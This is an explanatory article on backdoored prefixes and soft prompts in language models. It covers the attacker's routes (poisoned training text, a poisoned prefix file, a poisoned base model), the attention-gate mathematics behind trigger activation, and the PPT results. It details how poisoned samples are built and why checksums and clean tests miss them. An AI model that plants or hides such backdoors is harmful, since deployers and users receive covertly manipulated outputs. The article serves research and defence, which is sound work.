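# Backdoors in prefix tuning: how poisoned prefixes work and why they are hard to detect

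## Prefix tuning, backdoors and the three ways an attacker gets in

Prefix tuning adapts a large language model to a particular job, such as summarising news articles or sorting customer reviews, without changing the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during its original training. It trains a small block of vectors, the prefix, which the software places in front of whatever text the model processes. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the method.

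A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can add a backdoor by training the prefix on a suitable mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The model then handles ordinary text normally but gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present.

Methods like this are attractive mainly because they use fewer resources than full fine-tuning, the older approach, which updates every weight and leaves a complete copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would take about 35 terabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) keeps one shared copy of the pretrained model, called the base model, and trains a small set of added parameters for each task.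 Prefix tuning is one of several PEFT methods.

### From attention to a trained prefix

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has a step called attention, in which one position draws on others. The layer computes a key and a value for every position. The key labels what the position holds, and the value is the content that other positions can draw on. The layer then compares the current position's query, which it also computes, with the keys of the positions it can attend to, and blends their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match closely. A key and a value don't have to come from a word. If the software inserts an extra pair, the layer compares the query with its key in the same way.

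Li and Liang got the idea for prefix tuning from prompting. Putting "Barack" in the context makes a language model give "Obama" a much higher probability as the next word, without changing any weights. Li and Liang wanted a context that would steer a model through an entire task. Written instructions mostly failed at the time. In their preliminary tests, GPT-2 and BART, two models much smaller than GPT-3, could not follow a request to summarise a table in one sentence. Searching for better wording is also difficult, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts numbers in small steps, and words can't be adjusted that way. Li and Liang therefore trained the prefix's vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to words.

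The trained prefix consists of m virtual tokens. Each virtual token is a position that matches no word and has its own trained key and value vectors in every layer of the model. θ denotes the weights of the base model, and φ denotes all the numbers in the prefix. At a virtual token, the model reads the stored vectors from φ and computes nothing. At a real token, it computes the key and value as usual from the token and its context. The prefix is always part of that context, so φ influences every position after the prefix.

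Training uses the same objective as full fine-tuning. Take pairs of an input x and a desired output y, for instance an article and its summary, and look for the prefix that makes the desired outputs most probable:

max over φ of Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ, φ)

The sum runs over every token yᵢ of every output in the training set, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the input and the output so far. Full fine-tuning maximises the same sum over θ. Prefix tuning uses θ in every calculation but never changes it. Li and Liang swap the letters, using φ for the model and θ for the prefix. The notation here follows Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024), who poisoned the training text of prefix-tuned text generators in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*.

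Updating the prefix directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix together with a network that expands it to full size. After training, they discarded the network and saved only the finished prefix.

That file is small. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each of its keys and values is 768 numbers long, so a prefix of 50 virtual tokens contains 12 × 50 × 2 × 768 = 921,600 numbers, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. That is roughly 0.7% of the model's 124 million or so parameters, and takes up under 4 megabytes at four bytes a number. Li and Liang often used a smaller share. On GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters, 24 layers, keys and values of 1,024 numbers), they trained about 250,000 to 500,000 numbers per task, which matches the formula for five and ten virtual tokens.

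Prefix tuning performed about as well as full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. On restaurant descriptions, it scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference texts, while full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On news summaries, a prefix 0.1% of the model's size scored somewhat lower than full fine-tuning, at 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a similar measure. A few hundred thousand parameters can therefore change the behavior of a model a thousand times larger, whether a legitimate user or an attacker trains them.

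Two related methods, prompt tuning and LoRA, come up often in research on poisoned prefixes. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed prompt tuning as a simplification of prefix tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. It trains vectors at the input only, and the frozen layers compute all the keys and values. Five such vectors for an 11-billion-parameter model contain 20,480 numbers; 50 of them for GPT-2 small would contain 38,400, a twenty-fourth of the prefix above. Training only the input can work less well on small models. When Li and Liang tried it, their restaurant score fell from 69.7 to 62.2 at best, though Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters. "Soft prompt" is the general name for trained vectors that stand in for a written prompt, and a prefix is a soft prompt that acts in every layer. LoRA,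 the most widely used PEFT method, instead adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W, giving W + BA, and trains only B and A. The owner can fold BA into W before deployment, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) highlights this advantage over prefix tuning. A prefix can't be folded into the weights this way, so the serving software has to load it as a separate object beside the model.

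### Backdoors and how researchers score them

An online shop might use a prefix-tuned model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and send the negative ones to a complaints desk. A dishonest seller wants to keep complaints about their goods from reaching that desk. The shop has 950 honest, correctly labelled reviews, and the seller adds 50 complaints that each contain the meaningless word "cf" and are labelled "positive". The shop trains its prefix on all 1,000. If the attack works, the model still sorts ordinary reviews properly, but it classifies complaints containing "cf" as positive, so they never reach the desk.

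The trigger here is "cf". Researchers favour it because it rarely occurs in real text, but a trigger can also be a whole sentence or a style of writing. An input without the trigger is a clean input. The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker planted, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the shop tests the model on 200 clean reviews and it labels 184 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. If the seller adds "cf" to 200 complaints and the model labels 198 of them positive, the attack success rate is 99%. The seller needs both figures to be high. The shop will deploy only a model that does well in its own tests, which contain no "cf".

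Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, put the attacker's aim into a single training objective, in which θ again stays fixed:

min over φ of the average of L(f(x; θ, φ), y) + L(f(x*; θ, φ), y*)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer f is. The clean input x comes with its true label y, and the triggered input x* comes with the label y* that the attacker wants. The left-hand term covers the shop's legitimate task, and the right-hand term trains the model to give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Training does not distinguish between the two terms, so the link between "cf" and "positive" is learned like any other pattern in the data, and it is unusually easy to fit.

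Papers measure the share of poisoned data differently. Jiang and colleagues divide the planted samples by the whole training set, as in the shop example. In *PPT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) divide them by the clean samples only, so their "poison ratio" of 0.1 is about 9% by Jiang's measure. Attack success rates are also above zero for a model without a backdoor, because it still makes mistakes. With a clean soft prompt on BERT, an early language model from Google, Du and colleagues measured a "success rate" of 10.5% on film reviews and about 30% on the harder task of deciding whether a passage answers a question. A model that writes free text has no label to flip, so studies of summarisers instead measure how much of the attacker's text appears in the output.

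### Planting samples in the victim's training text

The seller in the example only needed a way to get text into someone else's training set. Jiang and colleagues give their attacker the same access. The attacker can add a limited number of samples before training starts, but has no access to θ and neither controls nor knows how the victim will train. The victim unknowingly produces the poisoned prefix.

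Attackers often have opportunities to poison training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as routes. Text for fine-tuning also often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility but notes that its feasibility has been studied less than that of poisoning the public web.

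An attacker may need to plant very little text. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and 100 were too few. When the team fine-tuned already trained models, the number of planted samples again mattered more than their share of the data. They did not test prefix tuning, which trains far fewer parameters, so the figure of 250 should not be carried over to it. But task datasets are small, so poisoning 1% of a set of a few thousand samples takes only a few dozen texts.

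The attacker cannot be sure the backdoor will work, because the victim chooses the number of virtual tokens and the length of training, and the attacker cannot test the result before it goes live. The planted texts also stay in the dataset, where a careful owner could in principle find them.

### Publishing a ready-made poisoned prefix

An attacker who trains the prefix themselves has neither problem. They set the poison rate, check clean accuracy and attack success, and release the file only when both are satisfactory. The victim never sees a poisoned sample. Du and colleagues attacked prompt tuning this way. They describe a malicious service provider or group that uploads a trained soft prompt to a site such as GitHub, where others download it and load it into their own copy of a public model.

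This takes more knowledge than planting text. The attacker has to know which base model the victim runs, because the vectors fit the model they came from. That is seldom a secret, since most users choose from a handful of well-known public models. The vectors can sometimes work on other models too. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) moved poisoned prompts between medical image-text models and found that the backdoors carried over, but unevenly. The attacker also needs data for the task. Du and colleagues consider attackers who have the victim's actual dataset, similar data (such as a different collection of film reviews), or only data from another field (such as film reviews when the victim is filtering spam).

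The attacker then has to get someone to use the file. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026), a paper on image models, describes a plausible approach in which the attacker offers a small plug-in on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and attracts users with a label such as "accuracy-booster" that promises better performance. Khan and colleagues describe a service that needs no such lure. A user hands over clean, correctly labelled medical data, and the provider trains a soft prompt on it and returns the prompt with a backdoor inside. Clean data doesn't protect the user, because the provider controls everything that happens to it afterwards. Neither paper trains a prefix in a language model, but the method of delivery would work for any small trained file.

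*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in image models, a backdoor planted in a prompt is limited to that prompt, so a victim who switches to another prompt is rid of it.

### Publishing a poisoned base model

Yang and colleagues avoid that limit by attacking the base model. A victim who downloads the tampered model and trains a soft prompt on clean data, as instructed, still ends up with a backdoored system.

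The attacker may know very little about the victim. In the scenario *LMSanitator* (2023) describes, the attacker has no access to the victim's training data and doesn't know how the victim will build the prompt. The attacker publishes a backdoored language model on Hugging Face and advertises it as well suited to detecting spam. A company adopts the model for its spam filter. The attacker then sends the filter test messages to learn whether the backdoor is there and, if it is, puts the right trigger into each spam e-mail.

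Yang and colleagues assume the attacker also has data resembling the victim's. The attacker needs this data because the backdoor stays dormant until both a learned prompt and the trigger are present, and the prompt does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the model. The attacker therefore simulates the victim's training by training a prompt on the similar data with the model frozen, then freezing the prompt and altering the model, and repeating both steps. In a test with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the model assigned 98.66% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's chosen class, even though the attacker did not tamper with the victim's prompt training.

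The attacker needs the most resources here. They have to modify a whole model, keep it good enough that people want to use it, and get those people to trust its source, which is much more work than uploading a prefix of a few megabytes. But a single release can reach everyone who builds on the model.

### What frozen weights leave open

A common precaution with downloaded models is to compare checksums, short strings computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly differ if even one byte has changed. If only the prefix is poisoned, the base model still passes this check because it is identical to the one its developer released. Safety tests run on the base model alone will miss the backdoor for the same reason. Khan and colleagues similarly describe the attacker they study as compromising a deployment "without modifying model weights".

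A checksum of the prefix file adds little protection. It shows that the file is the one its publisher uploaded, but here the publisher is either the attacker or an honest person who trained on poisoned text. For a poisoned base model, a checksum helps only if the attacker passes the file off as a well-known model whose real developer has published the correct checksum. With LoRA, merging the update into the weights changes the weight file, so it no longer matches the original. This happens with every merged model, so the mismatch isn't evidence of an attack.

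The prefix in the GPT-2 example is only 0.7% of the size of the model, but it changes all of the model's behaviour because it is in the context of every token the model processes. However, Li and Liang designed prefixes so that many users could share one base model, each with a separate prefix, even within a single batch of requests. A poisoned prefix therefore affects only the requests that load it, and deleting the file removes the backdoor completely.

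No such remedy exists when the backdoor is in θ. Prefix tuning updates only φ, so anything an attacker wrote into the base model is still there afterwards. Full fine-tuning may overwrite it. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, poisoned Meta's LLaMA model so that the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" triggered the backdoor, then trained the model on clean data. The attack success rate was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after each of the four PEFT methods tested.

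Prefix tuning leaves a poisoned model's weights unchanged, but it can still make the backdoor less effective. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the attacks succeeded 58.83% of the time on average after P-tuning v2, which trains vectors in every layer much as prefix tuning does, compared with 90.43% after a version with fewer trainable parameters. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting. But the poisoned weights had not changed, so it seems more likely that the trained vectors outweighed the backdoor on some inputs. The backdoor would then still be in the model for the next person who trains a prefix on it.

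## How one fixed prefix can react to a trigger and leave clean text alone

After training, a prefix is a fixed block of numbers. The online shop's software loads the same φ for an honest review as for a complaint containing "cf", and nothing in the file checks for "cf". Any difference in how the prefix affects the two texts must come from attention, which combines the fixed numbers with each input text.

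### The gate in an attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads, which carry out the same calculation side by side with different weights. A head scores each key against the current query q by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It turns each score s into a positive weight, eˢ, and averages the values using these weights. For a text with keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the output without a prefix is

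h = (e^(q·k₁) v₁ + e^(q·k₂) v₂ + …) / C

where C is the sum of all the weights. (The formula leaves out a constant that scales the scores.)

A prefix adds its own keys and values to the same average. Let P be the sum of the virtual tokens' weights, and let h_P be the output the head would give if the prefix were its entire context. The top of the fraction becomes C·h + P·h_P and the bottom becomes C + P, so

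output = (1 − λ) h + λ h_P, where λ = P / (P + C)

He, Zhou and colleagues derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) and called λ a gating variable. The head blends its ordinary output with the prefix's contribution, and λ sets the proportions. Both P and C depend on the query, so λ can be tiny for one text and large for another while φ stays the same.

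Suppose the prefix has one virtual token and the weights of the text sum to 10. A query from a clean review scores −3 against the virtual token's key, so the virtual token's weight is e⁻³, about 0.05, and λ is 0.05 / 10.05, about 0.005. A query from a triggered review scores 4, so the weight is e⁴, about 54.6, and λ is 54.6 / 64.6, about 0.85. The scores differ by 7, which makes the second weight e⁷, or roughly 1,100, times the first.

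The virtual token's value determines how the trigger changes the head's output. Suppose later layers use one number from this head, and a positive number counts towards "complaint" while a negative one counts towards "praise". On a complaint, ordinary attention gives 2, and the value stored in the virtual token is −6. Without the trigger, the head's output is 0.995 × 2 − 0.005 × 6, or about 1.96. With the trigger, it is about −4.8, which counts towards "praise".

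The backdoor stays dormant on clean text because almost none of the harmful value reaches the output, even though it is always in the prefix file. The shop's tests contain only clean reviews, so they measure the model when the harmful value has almost no effect.

The gate never closes completely, because eˢ is never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical survey of fine-tuning methods, shows that no prefix is exactly neutral in an ordinary attention head. A poisoned prefix therefore shifts clean outputs a little too. In the toy case, the output shifts from 2 to 1.96, which would change a review's label only if the review was already borderline.

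A working prefix also has to help with the shop's legitimate task, so it must noticeably affect at least some clean text. A prefix with several virtual tokens can do this and still react to the trigger, because h_P is a weighted average of the tokens' values and those weights also depend on the query. Some virtual tokens can receive attention on every review and support the sorting task, while others receive it only when the trigger is present.

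Unpoisoned prefixes can have a nearly constant effect in one layer and respond to the input in another. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained ten virtual tokens on GPT-2 to classify the emotion in a text and recorded how the prefix's share of attention was split among them. In layer 1, the split was almost the same for every input, so the prefix always pushed the output in nearly the same direction. In layer 3, the shares of three virtual tokens varied a lot from one input to the next.

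Other things being equal, a backdoor that relies on the gate should also be weaker in long texts. If the complaint is ten times as long and its weights sum to 100, λ on the triggered text falls from 0.85 to 0.35. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this dilution for unpoisoned prefixes and reports that longer prefixes moved a model's attention further from its original pattern.

The gate λ also explains why an owner can't fold a prefix into the base model's weights as they can with LoRA. Without a prefix, a head that sees a single token applies a fixed linear map to it and adds a constant. Li and colleagues show that a head with a prefix generally can't be described this way, because λ changes with the input, so no new weights for that head can reproduce its output. LLaMA-Adapter, a related method, averages the virtual tokens and the text separately, scales the virtual tokens' average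 by a trained gate that is the same for every input, and adds the two averages. With a single virtual token, this would add the same vector to every text. In prefix tuning, virtual tokens and words split one total of attention, so the gate depends on the text.

### How the trigger reaches the query

The toy case assumes that a triggered review produces a different query. Training the prefix can't create this difference directly, because the frozen weights compute the queries. In the first layer, a query depends only on the token and its position. The query at "cf" can therefore be unusual, but the query at the last word of the review is the same whether or not "cf" came earlier, apart from the effect of a shift in position. GPT-2 predicts the label at the last position, so information about the trigger has to reach that position.

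The base model's own attention can carry information about the trigger to the last word. GPT-2 learned to predict each word from the words before it, so its heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. After a few layers, the vector at the last word contains traces of much of the review. If "cf" has left a trace, a query computed from that vector can score highly against a virtual token's key in a later layer. The prefix can also strengthen the trace if the gate opens at "cf" itself in an early layer and adds the prefix's value there, which gives heads in later layers more to copy.

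A prefix can't recover information that the base model has lost. Petrov and colleagues give an extreme example in which one weight matrix is all zeros in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately after attention. The zeros erase everything about the input, and no prefix can restore it. Normal training wouldn't produce such a model, but an untrained model has a milder form of the same problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that prefix tuning on a GPT-2 with random weights did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. On the pretrained GPT-2, the same method matched or beat separate classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors.

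### What a prefix can't change within a layer

The formula for λ also implies that a prefix can't change the ratios between the attention weights of the words for a given query and text, because it adds to the total weight but leaves each word's weight as it was. If three words have weights of 6, 3 and 1, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. When the triggered query gives a virtual token a weight of 54.6, their shares drop to about 9.3%, 4.6% and 1.5%, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Petrov and colleagues proved that, in general, the prefix scales down the attention on every word by the same factor, 1 − λ, and adds a bias built from its own values to the output. They confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA. Full fine-tuning can change the ratios because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

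This makes a large difference in small models. Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, and a prefix with one virtual token reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

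A prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. The same team trained a model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two) without indicating which one to perform, so the model picked among them roughly at random. Adding a prefix made it perform whichever task the researchers chose, with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of ten virtual tokens learned to sort the digits and then add one, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% at replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires finding and counting repeats. The number of parameters was not the obstacle, because a small LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as a prefix of 12 virtual tokens reached 92% on that task, while the prefix itself reached 0%.

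Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompting and prefix tuning can't steer a model towards new adversarial behaviours. That isn't reassuring about backdoors like the one in the shop example, because the seller doesn't need the model to learn anything new. The model can already label a review "positive", and the seller only needs it to do so when it shouldn't. That looks much more like choosing among four known tasks than like learning to sort backwards, and the backdoors that Du and colleagues planted in soft prompts are consistent with this reading. The result may rule out a backdoor that requires a skill the base model lacks. But large pretrained models have many skills, some of them harmful, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their findings on toy problems apply to such models.

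### How the effect builds up over layers

The fixed ratios hold only within a layer. Once a prefix has changed the output of one layer, the next layer computes its queries and keys from different vectors, and its attention can change. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let tᵢ be the first layer's ordinary output at position i, λᵢ the gate there, and μ the value of a single virtual token. H is the frozen matrix that the second layer uses to turn two vectors into a score. With the prefix, the score between positions i and j becomes

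(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) tᵢHtⱼ + λⱼ(1 − λᵢ) tᵢHμ + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) μHtⱼ + λᵢλⱼ μHμ

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The prefix contributes the other three.

Using the earlier numbers, let i be the last word of the review, where λᵢ is 0.005, and let j be the trigger "cf", where the gate has opened and λⱼ is 0.85. Suppose all the original scores are 1 and tᵢHμ is 5. The last two terms almost vanish because both contain the tiny λᵢ. The score for "cf" rises to about 4.4, mostly from the second term. For any other word, λⱼ is 0.005 and the score stays close to 1. After the exponential, "cf" gets about 28 times as much weight as any other word, whereas without the prefix all the weights would be equal. So the first layer's prefix can pull the last word's attention towards the trigger in the second layer, which the second layer's own prefix couldn't do.

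*PrefixMemory-Tuning* also reports measurements on larger language models in which prefix tuning significantly altered attention patterns. This is consistent with the proof because the prefix takes a share of the attention, which alters the overall pattern even in the first layer, and higher layers receive altered inputs. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and add that the limit on a single layer doesn't establish a limit on the whole network.

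Each prefix term in the formula depends on the content of at most one position. A prefix can therefore make the next layer attend more to a certain kind of word, but it can't directly create a new rule about how two words relate. A trigger such as "cf" doesn't need such a rule, because the word only has to appear somewhere. The limit should matter more when the trigger is a relation between words, such as the same noun appearing twice, and the base model doesn't already track that relation. The failure to count repeated digits supports this, though only in a very small model.

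### How much a prefix can do in principle

About four months after publishing the limit, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a result that seems to contradict it. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* shows that, with suitable frozen weights, a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one in a space of many dimensions. The hypersphere is less artificial than it sounds, because a standard step in transformers rescales vectors to a common length.

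In their proof, each virtual token has a key that marks a location on the sphere and a value that stores the output wanted there. A query gives the most weight to the nearest keys, so the head's output is close to the values stored with them. Using more virtual tokens makes the approximation finer. If the output has to change abruptly between neighbouring points, the keys must be longer, so that each token affects only a small area.

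A backdoor is a function of this kind. It gives ordinary answers for most inputs and the attacker's answer for the few in the region where triggered texts land. How abruptly its output has to change depends on how far apart the base model places triggered and clean texts.

The 2024 result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because it depends on frozen weights that Petrov and colleagues designed for the purpose. Their attention head keeps inputs, pin locations and stored answers in separate parts of each vector and blocks attention between words. For functions of a whole text of T tokens, the construction needs T + 2 attention layers with very particular weights, which they think training on real data is highly unlikely to produce. The prefix length that the theorem guarantees is enough is also far from practical. In the smallest dimension covered, it grows as the 378th power of the accuracy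 required. This is an upper bound, so much shorter prefixes may be enough.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that, in real models, the prefix changes how the model processes individual tokens, while the frozen attention mixes information between tokens as it did before. A word trigger fits this explanation well because the prefix only has to change how the model processes one token, and the base model can spread the result to other tokens.

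More recent theory covers a wider range of frozen models. *Ask, and it shall be given* (ICLR 2025) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. That transformer again has to be a special one, but Hsu and Lai (2026) removed this requirement in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They proved that a soft prompt can make a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. This requires longer prompt vectors, more of them or a wider network, and reducing one of these increases the others.

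A suitable prefix can exist without training ever finding it, which may explain why prefix tuning barely beat guessing on the random GPT-2. Hsu and Lai calculated their prompts by solving equations for a known target function, whereas prefix tuning has to find its vectors from a limited set of examples, using gradient descent through many layers. An attacker who poisons someone else's training text therefore depends entirely on that training to find a suitable prefix.

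Other work studies the limits of prompt tuning. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) criticises the earlier universality proofs for relying on synthetic weights and studies how much a soft prompt can memorise in an arbitrary transformer. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks, and a prompt as evidence about which task applies. On this view, a prompt can select well among tasks that pretraining covered, but some targets require changes to the weights. None of these results shows how many virtual tokens a backdoor would need in a real language model. The general theorems show that attention does not inherently rule out a backdoor, which the successful attacks had already demonstrated.

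### Which triggers should be easiest to learn

The gate mechanism suggests that triggers should work best when the base model already places their queries far from clean ones. In the toy case, the virtual token's key has to score 7 points higher on triggered queries than on clean ones. For a key p, that gap is p·(q_triggered − q_clean), which can't exceed the length of p times the distance between the two queries. Halving that distance doubles the minimum key length needed for the same gap. A longer key also magnifies the ordinary differences among clean queries, so some clean texts may open the gate and lower clean accuracy.

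Triggers that the base model already represents distinctly should therefore be the easiest to learn, although this is an inference from the mathematics that nobody appears to have tested directly. "cf" is a good candidate because few real reviews contain anything like it. A writing style could also work if any of the model's layers represent style, even though a person reading the reviews might notice nothing odd. A change that barely moves the model's internal vectors should be difficult to learn, however much poisoned data the attacker supplies.

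A distinct trigger may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues found that rare words are weak triggers in text generation, where the trigger has to influence a whole sequence of output tokens. The prefix also has to both react to the trigger and produce the attacker's text.

Long keys would be a poor warning sign of a backdoor. Petrov and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found larger vectors in trained prefixes than in ordinary words, with no attacker involved. Their theory explains this, since any task that requires sharp distinctions needs long keys.

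### What researchers have seen inside backdoored models

Several studies of backdoored models generally find that attention is drawn to the trigger. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) compared a clean model with a backdoored one on a text containing a trigger that the model splits into two tokens, "u" and "w". The position used for classification attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12 of the backdoored model but not of the clean one. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) reports the same concentration in backdoored BERT models, but only in a small set of heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that, in several models, the attention of certain heads becomes unusually uniform when a trigger is present.

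None of these studies is about a poisoned prefix. An attacker who changes a model's weights can directly make a head attend to the trigger, while a prefix has to work through its effect on later layers. No one appears to have published head-by-head measurements of λ for a poisoned prefix on clean and triggered versions of the same texts. The closest evidence is Petrov and colleagues' plot for an emotion classifier, but that prefix was not poisoned, and the plot shows how attention was divided among the virtual tokens, not how much the prefix received in total.

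The gap matters because a prefix could also support a backdoor with a gate that hardly moves. Suppose a unit in a frozen MLP outputs zero until its input exceeds 3, and the trigger raises that input only from 0 to 2. A prefix that adds 2 on every text brings the input to 2 on clean text and 4 on triggered text, so the unit responds only when the trigger is present. The prefix adds the same amount each time, and the frozen model's threshold makes the response depend on the trigger. This mechanism also requires the base model to represent the trigger, so the prediction about easy triggers would hold whether or not the gate moves much.

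Researchers could tell the two apart by running a triggered text through the model while holding λ in every head at its value on the clean version of the same text. If the attacker's output disappeared, the backdoor would depend on the gate, and a defender could look for heads where λ jumps. If the output still appeared, monitoring λ would miss the backdoor.

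## The first backdoored soft prompts, 2022 to 2024

Researchers built working backdoors in soft prompts before most of this theory existed. Du and colleagues published PPT in 2022, before Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix can and can't change within a layer. In PPT, the attacker trains the soft prompt and hands it over. Most later studies gave the attacker the same control. Most also used prompt tuning, which trains vectors only at the input, so they provide limited evidence about prefixes.

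### A shortcut from "cf" to a label

PPT treats classification as filling in a blank. The software puts 20 trained vectors before a review and adds "is" and a blank after it. The frozen model predicts a word for the blank, and a fixed list maps that word to a label, for example "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The backdoor therefore only has to make one word more probable in the blank whenever "cf" appears. Du and colleagues describe this as a shortcut between the trigger word and the target label word.

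To build the training data, the attacker copies some samples that don't have the target label, inserts the trigger "cf", changes their label to the target and adds the copies to the original dataset. If the target is "positive", the same complaint can appear without "cf" as "negative" and with "cf" as "positive". Only the trigger distinguishes the two versions, so training can fit both only by using it.

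PPT minimises the same two-part loss that Zhao, Jia and colleagues later gave in their survey, with one average over the clean samples and one over the triggered samples. As printed in PPT, the second term counts wrong answers. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly because it changes in jumps, so the training presumably used the ordinary loss for both terms. The formula weights the two averages equally, but if training simply runs through the merged dataset, only about one in eleven samples is triggered at PPT's default setting.

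A small share of poisoned samples is enough because samples that the model already gets right hardly affect training. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the wanted word, and each sample pushes that word's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If the model labels a clean complaint correctly with a probability of 0.99, but gives the target word a probability of only 0.01 when "cf" is added, the clean sample has a strength of 0.01 and the triggered copy 0.99. One triggered sample that the model hasn't learned yet therefore has as much effect as 99 clean ones that it has.

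Du and colleagues ran the attack on eight datasets with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. The attack success rate was between 99.19% and 100% in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. On SST-2, a standard test set of film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 90.71% to 90.48% on BERT and from 93.11% to 92.08% on RoBERTa, and it stayed the same on T5.

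T5 lost substantial accuracy on tasks that compare two texts, contrary to the abstract's claim of "almost no accuracy sacrificed". When the model had to decide whether a passage answers a question, its clean accuracy fell from 92.53% to 81.36%, or about 600 more errors on 5,463 test items. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile on such tasks. An owner who knew roughly what a clean soft prompt scores would notice an 11-point loss and probably wouldn't deploy the file.

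### How much poison, how many backdoors

Du and colleagues then varied the settings on SST-2. Moving "cf" within the review made no difference to attack success. Four other triggers ("bb", "mb", "mn" and "tq") worked at least 99% of the time, but all are as rare as "cf", so this test doesn't show whether an ordinary word would work.

The attack still worked well with about 300 poisoned samples added to 60,613 clean ones (0.5%), but it became unreliable below that ratio. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for soft prompts of 20 and 50 vectors.

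| Poisoned samples | BERT, 20 | BERT, 50 | RoBERTa, 20 | RoBERTa, 50 | T5, 20 | T5, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (0.1%) | 16.9 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 15.7 |
| 121 (0.2%) | 55.8 | 71.7 | 11.4 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 93.1 |
| 182 (0.3%) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 21.3 | 69.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 |

With 61 poisoned samples, the backdoor barely works, since even a clean soft prompt sends 7% to 11% of triggered reviews to the target label by mistake. The attack usually worked better with longer soft prompts. But on RoBERTa with a 50-vector soft prompt, it worked worse with 182 poisoned samples than with 121, which suggests that differences of about ten points can be due to chance. Testing on a single dataset also can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data, a question that Souly and colleagues later answered for other kinds of training.

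At the default amount of poison, one trained vector was enough for the attack to succeed 99% of the time. In models of this size, a vector is 768 numbers long.

Du and colleagues also tried to fit several backdoors into one soft prompt. They used film reviews with five possible ratings and gave each rating its own trigger. With five triggers at once, attack success averaged over 99% on all three models. Clean accuracy fell only slightly on BERT, from 49.86% to 49.36%, and by about two points on RoBERTa. On T5 it fell from 55.11% to 41.99%, although four triggers had not reduced it. They conclude that soft prompts have spare capacity, which holds for BERT and RoBERTa but is doubtful for T5.

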